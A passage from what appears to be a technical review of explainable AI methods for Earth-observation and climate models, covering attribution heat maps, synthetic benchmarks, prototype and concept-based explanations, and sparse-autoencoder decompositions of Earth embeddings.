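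Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below that one, and so on down to the pixels. In the "z-rule", each neuron's share is proportional to the signal it sent upwards:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad z_{ij}=w_{ij}\,x_i$$

Here $R_j$ is the share assigned to neuron $j$ in the upper layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is the total signal neuron $j$ received. Another popular version, the α1β0 rule, counts only the positive signals.

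As an example, a network has two input pixels, $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$. Neuron A adds the pixels and neuron B triples the second one, so both have a value of 3. The output is $2A-B=2x_1-x_2=3$, so the first pixel contributes 4 and the second contributes −1.

| Rule | Neuron A | Neuron B | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 6 | −3 | 4 | −1 |
| α1β0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The z-rule attributes both contributions correctly. The α1β0 rule ignores the negative signal from B, assigns the whole output to A, and passes a third of it to the second pixel. That pixel then appears to raise the output when it actually lowers it. A composite version of LRP uses the z-rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the α1β0 rule in the convolutional layers.

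Grad-CAM, whose formula appeared earlier, grew out of a method called class activation mapping. That method requires a network that averages each activation map $A_k$ over its $N$ cells and adds up the averages with weights $w_k$ to get the class score. Changing the order of the sums gives

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}A_{k,ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k A_{k,ij}\Bigr)$$

Apart from the factor $1/N$, the bracket is one cell's contribution, and the brackets for all the cells form the heat map. Grad-CAM computes the weights from gradients instead, so it also works, without retraining, on convolutional networks that lack the averaging step.

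### What changes with Earth data

A colour photograph has three channels, while a satellite image may have a dozen bands and a weather model hundreds of layers. Gradient methods and LRP can produce a separate map for each band. Grad-CAM produces one map for all of them, because the activation maps it uses already combine the bands. Grad-CAM can therefore highlight a wet field but cannot show whether infrared or radar data influenced the prediction.

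Photographs in standard datasets usually have one main subject, but a single satellite scene may contain forest, a river and housing. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* finds that Grad-CAM works poorly when an image has several labels. It also finds that some forms of LRP give a class much more or less relevance than its share of the image area suggests.

In a climate field, each cell always represents the same place. A fully connected network can therefore learn a separate weight for each place, and an analyst can average heat maps from many years. Averaging the heat maps of cat photographs would produce a blur, because the cats are in different positions.

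Borders also matter more. In deep networks the gradient can jump between almost identical inputs, which makes a gradient map look like static. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by adding random disturbances $e_k$ to the input and averaging the gradients:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x+e_k}$$

Xing and Sieber say this smoothing blurs geographic boundaries, but they don't measure the effect. SmoothGrad averages over altered copies of the image rather than over neighbouring pixels, so it doesn't necessarily blur borders. Grad-CAM does blur them, because the software enlarges a coarse map.

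### Two early case studies

Xing and Sieber used SHAP to explain a land-use network, VGG16, which has 16 layers and was designed for ordinary photographs. Their data had 100 images per class, and the network reached 89.1 per cent accuracy without fine-tuning. They chose two examples at random, one from its correct classifications and one from its errors.

The correct image showed a runway. In the second layer, SHAP marked some patches as supporting "runway" and others as counting against "river", but in the ninth layer it marked none as supporting "runway". The other image showed the overpass that the network had mistaken for a mobile home park. Xing and Sieber think that green space and cement appearing together misled the network. This is a guess based on looking at the patches, which they could have tested by painting over the green space and running the network again.

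They concluded that the highlighted patches have no geographic meaning. They called for explanation tools that are designed by and for geospatial scientists and use background knowledge from databases of geographic facts.

Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, carried out a much larger comparison. They trained VGG16 to recognise eight kinds of natural feature, such as craters, meanders and sand dunes, in 826 images. Its accuracy was 99.83 per cent on the training images and 88.05 per cent on the others. They then made heat maps with three methods and counted how many maps met each of six goals:

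| Goal | Relevant images | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark several objects of the same type | 73 | 30% | 71% | 79% |
| Mark several features of one object | 214 | 31% | 81% | 89% |
| Match the object's shape | 826 | 76% | 44% | 79% |
| Mark the important region | 826 | 81% | 58% | 87% |
| Stay clear despite several high-contrast areas | 207 | 86% | 87% | 53% |
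| Stay clear when object and background look alike | 152 | 82% | 78% | 50% |

Occlusion often marked only one of several volcanoes, for the reason in the example above. Grad-CAM drew a circle around an oval crater because its map is coarse. Integrated gradients picked up thin lines well, but in a picture of an erupting volcano it also marked the gas plume and the coastline. A second dataset of 540 images gave similar results. Hsu and Li concluded that no single method meets every goal and recommended using several together to check them against each other.

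Their percentages measure how well a map matches the object a person sees, not what the network uses. In an image of sand dunes, Grad-CAM highlighted the area around the dunes. Hsu and Li attribute this to an artefact of the method. They may be right, but the network may also have recognised the dunes by the desert around them. In that case, Grad-CAM's map would be correct and those from the other two methods would be wrong.

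### Why a plausible map can be wrong

A faithful method applied to a sensible network should produce a map that highlights the dunes, but so would a method that highlights dunes whatever the network does. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) makes this point with a photograph of a cat. A heat map that highlights the cat's ears makes sense to people, but this does not prove that the network relied on them.

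Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that this is a real danger. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which erases everything the network has learned, and made the heat maps again. In the best-known result, described in the review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), guided backpropagation failed the test. This method passes only positive gradients back through the network. A map that stays the same when all the learned weights are lost cannot explain what the network learned. On a satellite image, a method that only traced edges would outline fields and roads neatly even if the network were untrained.

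Adebayo and colleagues proposed a second check, in which the analyst trains a network on shuffled labels and sees whether the maps change. According to the review, both checks are necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

One reply is that experts can still detect wrong reasoning. If the heat map for a network that should recognise volcanoes highlights a caption in the corner, a geologist will notice, as Beker and colleagues noticed the false alarms from their detector of volcanic ground movement. Research on heat maps in general gives this some support. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of behavioural experiments, describes one where heat maps helped people spot incorrect predictions but made them worse at judging correct ones. In another, the maps helped people find biases, but this took a lot of effort and people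 were unsure what the maps meant. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps taught people some of the features a network was sensitive to but hardly helped them predict its output for new images.

The reply is sound as long as the expert treats an odd map as a hypothesis. Covering the caption and running the network again would show whether the caption affects its output. A plausible map is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to run such a test.

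### A climate benchmark with a known answer

Mamalakis and colleagues avoided the problem with a synthetic climate benchmark, which Krell and colleagues later adapted for their experiments on correlation. The output is again a sum of functions, one for each cell of a sea temperature map, $F(x)=\sum_i C_i(x_i)$, so the correct attribution of cell $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. In the original benchmark, each function bends at five points and is zero when the temperature is normal, and neighbouring cells have similar functions. Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million maps with 458 cells each and trained a fully connected network on 900,000 of them. They then produced heat maps for its predictions on the other 100,000 and correlated each heat map with the correct one.

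The network's $R^2$ was slightly above 0.99, compared with 0.65 for a linear regression. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP with the z-rule all had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the correct maps. Applying input times gradient to the linear regression gave only about 0.55, because the regression approximated $F$ poorly.

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps had an average correlation of almost zero. They measure sensitivity rather than contribution, so this doesn't mean they are wrong. If a cell's function is a straight line with a slope of 2, an anomaly of −0.5 has a gradient of 2 but a contribution of −1. About half of anomalies are negative, so the two measures have opposite signs in about half of all cells.

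The α1β0 rule did not preserve the signs of the contributions, as in the two-pixel example. In one test map, the Atlantic lowered the output, but the rule showed almost the whole ocean as raising it. Mamalakis and colleagues found that the rule gives every cell the sign of the prediction. When they applied it to a linear model, it marked only the cells that contributed positively, so the mixing of signs seems to arise in more complex models.

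The benchmark suits occlusion because $F$ is a sum of separate functions, so setting one cell to zero removes exactly $C_i(x_i)$ and no cell can mask the effect of another. Occlusion would score 1 on a network that had learned $F$ perfectly. Its score of 0.8 must therefore come from differences between the network and $F$, even though the network's $R^2$ is 0.99. A benchmark of this kind thus tests the network and the explanation method together.

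### Circles, squares and atmospheric rivers

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, built a second benchmark for convolutional networks. Each image has 65 by 65 pixels and contains circular and square frames of random size and position. The network classifies each image by which shape covers more area. If the answer is "circles", every circle pixel should have a positive attribution and every square pixel a negative one. The network trained on 450,000 images and correctly classified slightly more than 99 per cent of the 50,000 test images.

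These are the correlations with the correct maps in the two benchmarks. The figures for the shapes come from a few examples, but the researchers report a similar order across many images.

| Method | Temperature maps, fully connected network | Shapes, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, LRP with the z-rule | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Occlusion | 0.8 | – |
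| Deep SHAP | – | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP with the α1β0 rule | about 0.58 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |
| Composite LRP | – | 0.8–0.9 |

Composite LRP did best because it kept the signs and produced smooth maps, while the gradient methods were noisier. But the scores are valid only if the network uses the same pixels that the correct maps highlight. A network could calculate a square's area from its corners alone and still be accurate on the test images. A faithful map would then highlight only the corners and score badly.

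The researchers then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer so that its predictions stayed the same. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. Input times gradient, integrated gradients with a blank baseline, and most forms of LRP gave the inside of the frames no attribution and marked only their outlines. These methods assign zero attribution to any input of zero, even if it contributes to the output. For the function $\sum_i\cos(x_i)$, for example, each input of zero contributes 1, but input times gradient gives it 0. Deep SHAP and a version of LRP that spreads relevance evenly in the lowest layers gave similar results before and after the shift.

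In a more realistic test, a network classified maps from climate simulations by whether they showed zero, one, or at least two atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. Experts had marked the rivers on 456 simulated days, and the researchers cut each day's map into six pieces to get enough training data. The network was nearly twice as deep as the one used for the shapes and was 62 per cent accurate.

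For one map with two rivers, the gradient methods and LRP with the z-rule produced mostly noise, while composite LRP and Deep SHAP highlighted winds near both rivers. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that this result may make the network more trustworthy. The evidence is weak because it comes from one correct prediction by a network that is wrong 38 per cent of the time. It also relies on the explanation matching expectations, which the same researchers warn against. They recommend using several methods together and considering the known weaknesses of each.

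### Ranking methods by five properties

For most real networks the correct heat map is unknown, so researchers test properties that a good map should have. Deletion is the most common test of faithfulness. The analyst removes pixels from highest to lowest attribution and records how fast the prediction falls. Insertion starts from a blurred or empty image and adds the pixels in the same order. Both tests only compare methods with one another. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that even the method with the steepest fall may have missed pixels whose removal would make the prediction fall faster.

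Bommer and colleagues applied tests of five properties to two networks that predict the decade of an annual temperature map. The maps came from 40 climate simulations of the years 1920 to 2080. To make the tests comparable, they converted each result $q$ into a skill score relative to $q_r$, the result for a random heat map:

$$S=1-\frac{q}{q_r}\;\text{ if a perfect result is 0},\qquad S=\frac{q-q_r}{1-q_r}\;\text{ if it is 1}$$

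If a random map gets 0.8 on a test where 0 is perfect and a method gets 0.2, its skill is 0.75. These are results for the fully connected network:

| Property | Test | Skill | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Add slight noise to the input and measure the change in the heat map | 0.85–0.93 | Little difference |
| Faithfulness | Mask up to half of the cells, highest attributions first, and count how often the predicted decade stays the same | Up to 0.6 | Input times gradient, integrated gradients, LRP with the z-rule |
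| Randomisation | Disturb the network's weights and correlate the new heat map with the old one | 0.58–0.99 | Gradient and its smoothed versions |
| Complexity | Measure how far the attributions concentrate on a few cells | Up to 0.47 | Methods that estimate contributions |
| Localisation | Count how many of the top cells lie in the North Atlantic | Up to 0.33 | LRP with the α1β0 rule |

The properties can conflict. A heat map that is the same for every input would be perfectly robust, but it would explain nothing and fail the randomisation test. Localisation assumes that the network should rely on a region the analyst picked in advance. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores may mean they chose the wrong region, so localisation scores can reflect the analyst's expectations more than the quality of the method.

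The second network was convolutional, and its results contradict the benchmark with the shapes. Composite LRP was the most robust method but less faithful than the other forms of LRP that keep the signs. Bommer and colleagues think it drops some of the evidence to make the map more readable. Another possible reason is that their network had only one convolutional layer. Much of composite LRP's advantage comes from suppressing noise in deep networks, and a shallow network has little of it. The studies also define success differently. The benchmark scored explanations by their similarity to a known map, whereas Bommer and colleagues tested whether masking changed the prediction.

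Bommer and colleagues advise analysts to decide which properties their task requires, calculate skill scores for several methods, and choose accordingly. For the fully connected network they chose LRP with the z-rule and suggested adding SmoothGrad, which responds more strongly to changes in the network.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

No explanation method has proved best overall in recent work, and tests on satellite images are still rare. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026) found explanation methods of any kind in only 27 (19.7 per cent) of the studies it reviewed. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data for many later uses. *Survey of Multimodal Geospatial Foundation Models* (2025) states that most of the advanced ones for Earth data are hard to interpret, and that the field still needs standard measures of their stability.

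The most direct recent study, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, used satellite scenes to examine both heat-map methods and the tests that evaluate them. Tests of robustness and randomisation gave consistently more stable results than tests of faithfulness, although faithfulness is what most users want to know about. Faithfulness tests share the problems of methods that alter the image.

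Suppose forest covers 90 per cent of a scene and houses cover the rest. Deleting the top 10 per cent of pixels can remove every house but only a ninth of the forest. The score for "houses" then falls sharply while the score for "forest" barely changes, even if both heat maps are equally faithful. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, had a similar difficulty with photographs in which a leaf fills most of the frame, and treats insertion as more informative than deletion for such images. On insertion, two versions of Grad-CAM scored 0.932 and 0.925, only slightly above the 0.902 from adding pixels in random order.

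The result also depends on how the analyst deletes pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists the size of the deleted pieces, the values that replace them, and whether the test follows the predicted class or the true one. Filling gaps with a fixed value can distort the result, so newer tests use more realistic values. Piece size matters especially in Earth data because of spatial autocorrelation. If an analyst deletes single pixels from an image of a wheat field, the surrounding pixels still show that it is wheat.

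The most faithful method may also not be the most stable. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) compared methods on networks that outline objects in ordinary photographs. A method that alters whole regions did best on deletion, while a gradient method was the most stable and the fastest. A combination of the two beat the gradient method on deletion in all 17 comparisons, but it was slower. The methods ranked differently again on insertion, where broad maps tended to score better. An analyst with a satellite scene of forest and houses would therefore need to run deletion and insertion separately for each label, with several patch sizes, before choosing between heat maps.

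## Explanations by examples, concepts and learned features

A heat map can be faithful and still have no clear meaning. If it highlights one patch of a satellite scene that a network has classified as an airport, the user can't tell whether the score came from the patch's straight edges, grey concrete or parked aircraft. Xing and Sieber raised this problem in their land-use study. Obadic, Levering and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes*, that heat maps highlight raw pixels without explaining what they mean. Explanations can supply that meaning through a similar example, a test for a concept that people have named, or a search for the patch in a database of geographic facts.

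### Prototypes with a location

The prototype network in *This Looks Like That* (2018) recognises a woodpecker by matching its red head to a stored example, wherever in the picture the head appears. On a weather map the position often matters, since unusually warm water is a sign of El Niño only if it lies in the tropical Pacific. Barnes, Barnes and colleagues (2022), in *This Looks Like That There*, therefore gave each prototype a location. Their network works like this:

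1. A convolutional network turns the image into a coarse grid. Each cell has a list of numbers that summarises one region of the image.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network calculates its similarity to every cell, which is roughly $\ln(1+1/d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two lists.
3. It multiplies each similarity by a learned weight for the cell's position.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest result.
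5. It multiplies these results by a second set of weights and adds them up, which gives each class a number of points. The class with the most points is the prediction.

Suppose a prototype represents storm clouds over the Indian Ocean. A cell in the Indian Ocean at a distance of 0.5 from the prototype has a similarity of 1.61, and a cell in the Pacific at a distance of 0.1 has a similarity of 4.62. Without location weights, the Pacific cell would determine the score. With weights of 1 for the Indian Ocean and 0.01 for the Pacific, the similarities become 1.61 and 0.05, so the Indian Ocean cell determines the score.

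During training, the software repeatedly replaces each prototype with the most similar patch from a training image of the same class. This nearly always reduces accuracy somewhat, but every prototype then comes from a real image that the user can look up.

Barnes and colleagues first tested the network on artificial pressure maps, where the class depended on which corners had highs and lows. It was 96 per cent accurate, compared with 98 per cent for an ordinary network. Without location weights it scored 32 per cent, no better than guessing among three classes.

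The second test used the Madden–Julian oscillation, a pattern of tropical wind and storm clouds that moves east from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific over 30 to 60 days. The network had to classify each day as one of eight phases or as inactive, using maps of wind at two heights and of heat radiation leaving the Earth. It was 73 per cent accurate on 22 years of data that the researchers had held back, and never more than 30 per cent accurate without location weights. The ordinary network from which they built this one reached only 58 per cent, but the gap was partly due to chance. With six other random starts and divisions of the data, the ordinary network was more often slightly ahead.

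The network assigned 14 October 2008 to phase 2 mainly because the western Indian Ocean resembled its state on 18 November 1914. A meteorologist can compare the two days and judge the resemblance. The prototypes for phase 1 were more puzzling because most of them lay over the middle of the Pacific, although the storm clouds of that phase form over the Indian Ocean. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the network uses winds from an event that is forming or dying out, but the prototypes alone are not enough to confirm this.

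People can also misread why two patches match. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) shows a pair that a network treated as alike because of their texture, although people would expect them to be dissimilar. Maps with several variables add another ambiguity, since the match with 1914 could rest on the winds, the clouds or both. Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, address this by learning separate prototypes for each variable or satellite band. These are the accuracies in their three tests:

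| Task | Ordinary network | Joint prototypes | Separate prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial images of digits | 93.7% | 68.5% | 97.8% |
| Madden–Julian phases | 52.5% | 51.5% | 55.3% |
| Land use in satellite images | 94.5% | 93.2% | 92.6% |

The first task favours separate prototypes by design, because the correct label depends on a digit in one channel. The second task used different data and labels from those of Barnes and colleagues, so its 55.3 per cent is not comparable with their 73 per cent. On real data, separate prototypes changed accuracy little and made the explanations more specific. For one image of a river, the strongest match was in a shortwave infrared band, where water stands out. When Narayanan and Bergen added a channel of random noise to the climate data, the network learned weights close to zero for that channel's prototypes.

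### Testing for named concepts

A prototype still leaves it to the user to say what the two patches have in common. Concept activation vectors start from the name instead. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the method, which has these steps:

1. The analyst collects images that show a concept, such as dense housing, and a set of random images.
2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations $f(x)$ in one layer.
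3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept vector $v$.
4. For each image $x$, the analyst calculates how much the output $h$ would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
5. The concept's score for a class is the share of that class's images for which the output would rise.

$$S(x)=\nabla h\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\cdot v,\qquad \text{score}=\frac{\text{number of images with } S(x)>0}{\text{number of images}}$$

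Suppose a layer has two activations, the vector for dense housing is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of predicted income for one image is (−1, 0.5). The sensitivity is $-0.6+0.4=-0.2$, so more "dense housing" would lower the predicted income. The analyst also calculates scores for random vectors to check whether the concept's score differs from chance.

The score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity, not its size. If 90 of 100 images have a sensitivity of +0.01 and the other ten have −5, the score is 0.9. This suggests that the concept raises the output, even though the average sensitivity is −0.49.

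Obadic and colleagues applied the method to networks that predict household income in Paris from 18,446 aerial images, and a liveability score in 13 Dutch cities from 51,781. Their seven concepts came from a French land-cover dataset: water, natural vegetation, agriculture, sealed surfaces, and housing at three densities. They first trained each network to produce similar activations for images with similar outcomes, then trained it as usual. On test images, the added step raised $R^2$ for income from 0.55 to 0.65 and left it at 0.49 for liveability. They report that the concepts also corresponded more closely to ranges of income or liveability. $R^2$ measures prediction, so these values don't show that the concept scores are faithful.

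The main alternative is a concept bottleneck, whose explanation is faithful in the sense that the model computes its answer only from the predicted concepts. But the analyst needs concept labels for the study region, and some concepts are hard to see from above. In an earlier study of Dutch liveability, Levering and colleagues found that aerial images predicted the quality of buildings and of the physical environment much better than safety or amenities. *Aperture* (2026) presents a concept bottleneck for remote sensing that needs no training.

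Concept vectors don't require local labels, but *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that they can be inconsistent from layer to layer, mixed up with other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears. Such mixing seems likely in aerial images, because dense housing nearly always comes with sealed surfaces. A vector learned from examples of one may partly represent the other.

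### Looking the patch up

Unlike photographs of birds, satellite images have coordinates for every pixel, so software can name a highlighted patch by looking it up in a geographic knowledge graph. This is a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a runway and the airport it belongs to. The software converts the patch's pixels to coordinates, finds the objects recorded there, and follows their links. The explanation for an "airport" prediction could then be that the highlighted strip is a runway, which is part of an airport.

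Abitbol and Karsai, whose study Obadic and colleagues describe, did a simple version of this with a land-use map instead of a graph. They made Grad-CAM maps for predicted income in five French cities and matched the highlighted regions with land-use polygons. Motorways and railways were consistently associated with lower predicted income, while residential areas could be associated with high or low income depending on the city and district.

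The name in such an explanation comes from the map and correctly describes what is on the ground, but the network may be responding only to the strip's grey colour. To check, the analyst could use a concept vector trained on pictures of runways, or replace the strip with a grey car park and see whether the score changes.

### Splitting an Earth embedding into features

The missing meaning is a bigger problem for Earth embeddings. Two global products, Google's AlphaEarth and the Cambridge-led Tessera, summarise a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre pixel in 64 and 128 numbers respectively. Many researchers now feed these numbers into their models instead of images. An attribution can show that dimension 47 raised a prediction, but a single dimension can mean several things. In *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, Young and Keshav (2026) report that in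 Iowa, 93 per cent of the pixels with the lowest 2 per cent of values on one Tessera dimension were corn, and 68 per cent of those with the highest 2 per cent were developed land.

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, try to separate such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding $e$ as a long list $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds the embedding from it:

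$$z=\mathcal{S}(W_{\text{enc}}\,e+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ calculates a value for every entry, $\mathcal{S}$ sets most of them to zero, and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction in embedding space for each entry. The terms $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ are constants. Training minimises the squared difference between $e$ and $\hat e$. The standard version has 1,024 entries, called features, of which about 16 are active at each pixel. Because so few are active at once, the hope is that each feature will represent one thing. A pixel of wet cornfield might ideally have high values for "corn" and "wet soil" and zeros for "roof" and "glacier".

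The researchers trained three variants on 100,000 patches of land from around the world, each 640 metres wide, and tested them on another 100,000. The first test measures how much of the embeddings' variance the reconstructions fail to explain.

The second test measures spatial scale. For feature $j$ and a distance $h$, they calculated the semivariance, which is half the average squared difference between pixels that far apart:

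$$\gamma_j(h)=\frac{1}{2|P_h|}\sum_{(s,s')\in P_h}\bigl(z_j(s)-z_j(s')\bigr)^2$$

$P_h$ is the set of pixel pairs at distance $h$, and $z_j(s)$ is the feature's value at pixel $s$. Dividing by the feature's variance gives a number that rises towards 1 as pixels become unrelated. The correlation length is the shortest distance at which this number reaches 0.63.

Suppose a feature is 1 in strips of wheat 100 metres wide and 0 in equally wide strips of grass between them, so its variance is 0.25. Of the pairs of points 10 metres apart across the strips, one in ten straddles a boundary. The semivariance is therefore $\tfrac12\times0.1=0.05$, or 0.2 when divided by the variance. This ratio is 0.6 at 30 metres and 0.8 at 40 metres, so the correlation length is 40 metres. For strips 100 kilometres wide, it would be about 32 kilometres.

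The third test compares each feature with 14 published maps, whose classes the researchers sorted into 20 groups such as water and cropland. A feature matches a group if it can separate at least one of the group's classes from other pixels with an AUC of 0.65 or more. (A feature that is active everywhere except on water also counts as matching water.)

### A control with random directions

High scores on these tests could have a trivial cause. Earlier studies of language models had found that an autoencoder with random, untrained decoder directions nearly matches a trained one on common measures of interpretability. Benson and colleagues therefore built the same control. They drew 1,024 random directions, froze them, and trained only the encoder, which learns which directions to use for each pixel. The logic is that of the randomisation test for heat maps. These are the results for AlphaEarth:

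| | Raw dimensions | Trained autoencoders | Frozen random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left unexplained | – | 2.7% | 22% |
| Median correlation length | 1,240 km | 20–33 km | 23 km |
| Matches with the 20 groups | Median of 12 per dimension | At most one for 88% of features | At most one for 89% of features |

The random directions did as well as the trained ones on scale and on matching concepts, and failed only on reconstruction. They failed at reconstruction on Tessera too, leaving 47 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.4 per cent for the trained directions.

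The tie on concepts follows from arithmetic. Suppose a feature is active on 30 per cent of a group's pixels and nowhere else. Its activation is higher on a random pixel from the group than on a random pixel outside it 30 per cent of the time, and the two are equal otherwise, so the AUC is $0.3+0.7\times0.5=0.65$, which just meets the threshold. With 16 of 1,024 features active at each pixel, the average feature is active on only 1.6 per cent of pixels. Most features are therefore too rare to match any large group, let alone several.

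A feature that matches a single concept is weak evidence that the autoencoder has discovered that concept, because sparsity alone produces such features. Low reconstruction error is evidence that training has found structure in the embeddings, but it does not guarantee that people can interpret the features. The trained versions did slightly better than the random directions on two other measures. For example, at a lower threshold, their features matched 140 map classes, compared with 129 for the random directions, in one run each.

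The original complaint also applies here, because 80 per cent of the trained features match none of the 20 groups. Some of these features may mark real subtypes that the maps don't distinguish. Benson and colleagues looked for such subtypes by hand-picking three features that are active on woody vegetation and taking the 2,000 patches where each was most active. For one feature, 80 per cent of these patches had a tropical rainforest climate, and for another, 91 per cent had a subarctic or continental one. But when they divided forest patches into random compact regions, the regions matched maps of climate and natural vegetation about as well as the features did. Climate varies so smoothly that almost any compact region has a typical climate. Only field data could show whether the features separate types of vegetation or just parts of the world.

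The second application was a warning system for models used far from their training data, which flags pixels whose features are unlike those of the training pixels. For canopy-height predictions, distances between features ranked the errors better than distances between raw embeddings in 77 of 88 tests on AlphaEarth and 75 on Tessera. They did not help with elevation predictions, and on AlphaEarth a random sparse code improved the canopy results just as much. The researchers consider neither application "yet reliable enough for practical use".

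### Features that date fires

Young and Keshav trained a separate autoencoder for each region and used timing to identify features. They counted a feature as a fire feature if its values were higher in burned pixels than in unburned ones in the year after a fire, but not in earlier years, and if the difference had largely faded by the third year. On images of California's 2021 Dixie Fire, 32 of 1,024 features met these criteria. The average of those 32 features separated burned from unburned pixels with an AUC of 0.91.

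The full test covered 3,940 fires, storms, clearings, landslides, new water bodies and crop fields on six continents. Features chosen using some of these events placed 85 per cent of the remaining disturbances in the expected year or pair of years. The rate was lowest for Australian fires, at 62 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for random sets of features.

Young and Keshav also tested whether the fire features matter to a model that uses the embedding. They trained a linear classifier to find the burn, then subtracted the 32 fire features from the embeddings. The classifier's accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, while classifiers for slope direction and for trees versus grass did not get worse. Removing 32 random features had almost no effect.

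The random sets came from the same trained autoencoder, so they are a different control from frozen random directions. Features built on random directions might also date fires if screened the same way. That would weaken the case for training an autoencoder, but not the conclusion that the embeddings record fires.

The features record how severe a disturbance was, but not what caused it. The features for wind damage responded equally to logging, because both remove the canopy. Planned burns and wildfires were easier to tell apart, because planned burns are milder. An embedding made from surface images cannot distinguish causes that leave the same traces on the surface.

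The two products also encode different information. For 240 very large fires in the western United States, the fire features peaked in the expected year in 216 cases with Tessera but only 84 with AlphaEarth. AlphaEarth, however, separated corn from soy more clearly. *Annual Earth-observation embeddings encode wildfire disturbance and support simplified burned area mapping* (2026) likewise found that fires changed Tessera's embeddings strongly but AlphaEarth's only marginally. If fire appears unimportant in a model based on AlphaEarth, the reason may be that the embedding hardly registers brief fires.

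### Features of coordinates

*SatCLIP* (2023) trains a location encoder by pairing coordinates with satellite images, so that a place's embedding resembles that of its image. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti, Ricke and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to three location encoders. For SatCLIP and a climate-based encoder, the autoencoders' reconstructions explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in the embeddings. For GeoCLIP, which learned from photographs, they explained about half at random points on land and two-thirds at places that people visit.

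Some features marked the Amazon rainforest or Australian deserts. Others corresponded to a region more than a theme. For example, one was active on both farmland and desert in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. This is expected of a model whose only input is a position. Young and Keshav point out that such features can describe where a place is, but not what happened there.

Betti and colleagues also rebuilt the embeddings from a list of 2,000 geographic nouns, using around ten per place. For Siberia, GeoCLIP's top word was "tundra", but most of the others had no geographic meaning. The rebuilt embeddings matched the originals only roughly, with average cosine similarities between 0.30 and 0.46, where 1 means the same direction. For their heat maps, the researchers needed a neutral reference, but every coordinate is a real place. They used the North Pole because the training data contain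 few or no images from there.

### Places inside a language model

A language model's activations for "Leeds" and "Bradford" may encode that the two cities are close together. To test this, a researcher can record the activations for thousands of place names and train a simple model, called a probe, to predict each place's coordinates from them. In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) instead split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. They used spatial autocorrelation to show that some features follow geographic patterns.

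Such results show that the model contains information about location, but not that it uses this information to answer a question. Removing the features and checking whether the answers get worse, as Young and Keshav did for fire, would be a stronger test. The probe also needs to be tested on places far from those it was trained on. Otherwise, it may locate Bradford only because the activations for Bradford resemble those for Leeds. A feature that forms a neat cluster on the map needs a random control too, because Benson and colleagues cite research in which autoencoders scored about as well on untrained language models as on trained ones.

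### Written reasons and executed steps

Language models can also produce explanations in words, which seems to solve the problem of image patches that have no name. *Unbox Responsible GeoAI* includes a photograph of a house taken in Florida during Hurricane Ian in 2022. When prompted for the location, a Gemini model output Florida and listed the clues: palms next to pines, a single-storey stucco house with the garage in front, flat ground, and streaks of algae on the roof. The paper presents this as a promising route to explainable GeoAI.

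Such a text arguably counts as an explanation because a reader can check it. A relief worker can see whether the photograph contains palms and pines, and may know whether they grow together in Florida. If the clues are good, they support the answer however the model reached it.

The argument against counting this text as an explanation is that it is itself a prediction and may not describe the calculation behind the answer. The model might have recognised the photograph from its training data and still produced the same list. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* warns that such systems can produce "superficially convincing but ungrounded narratives". It cites a 2023 test in which GPT-4V described walking routes from annotated street maps and got all of about 25 wrong. Models have improved greatly since then, so the failure rate is out of date, but the test shows that a fluent account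 can be false.

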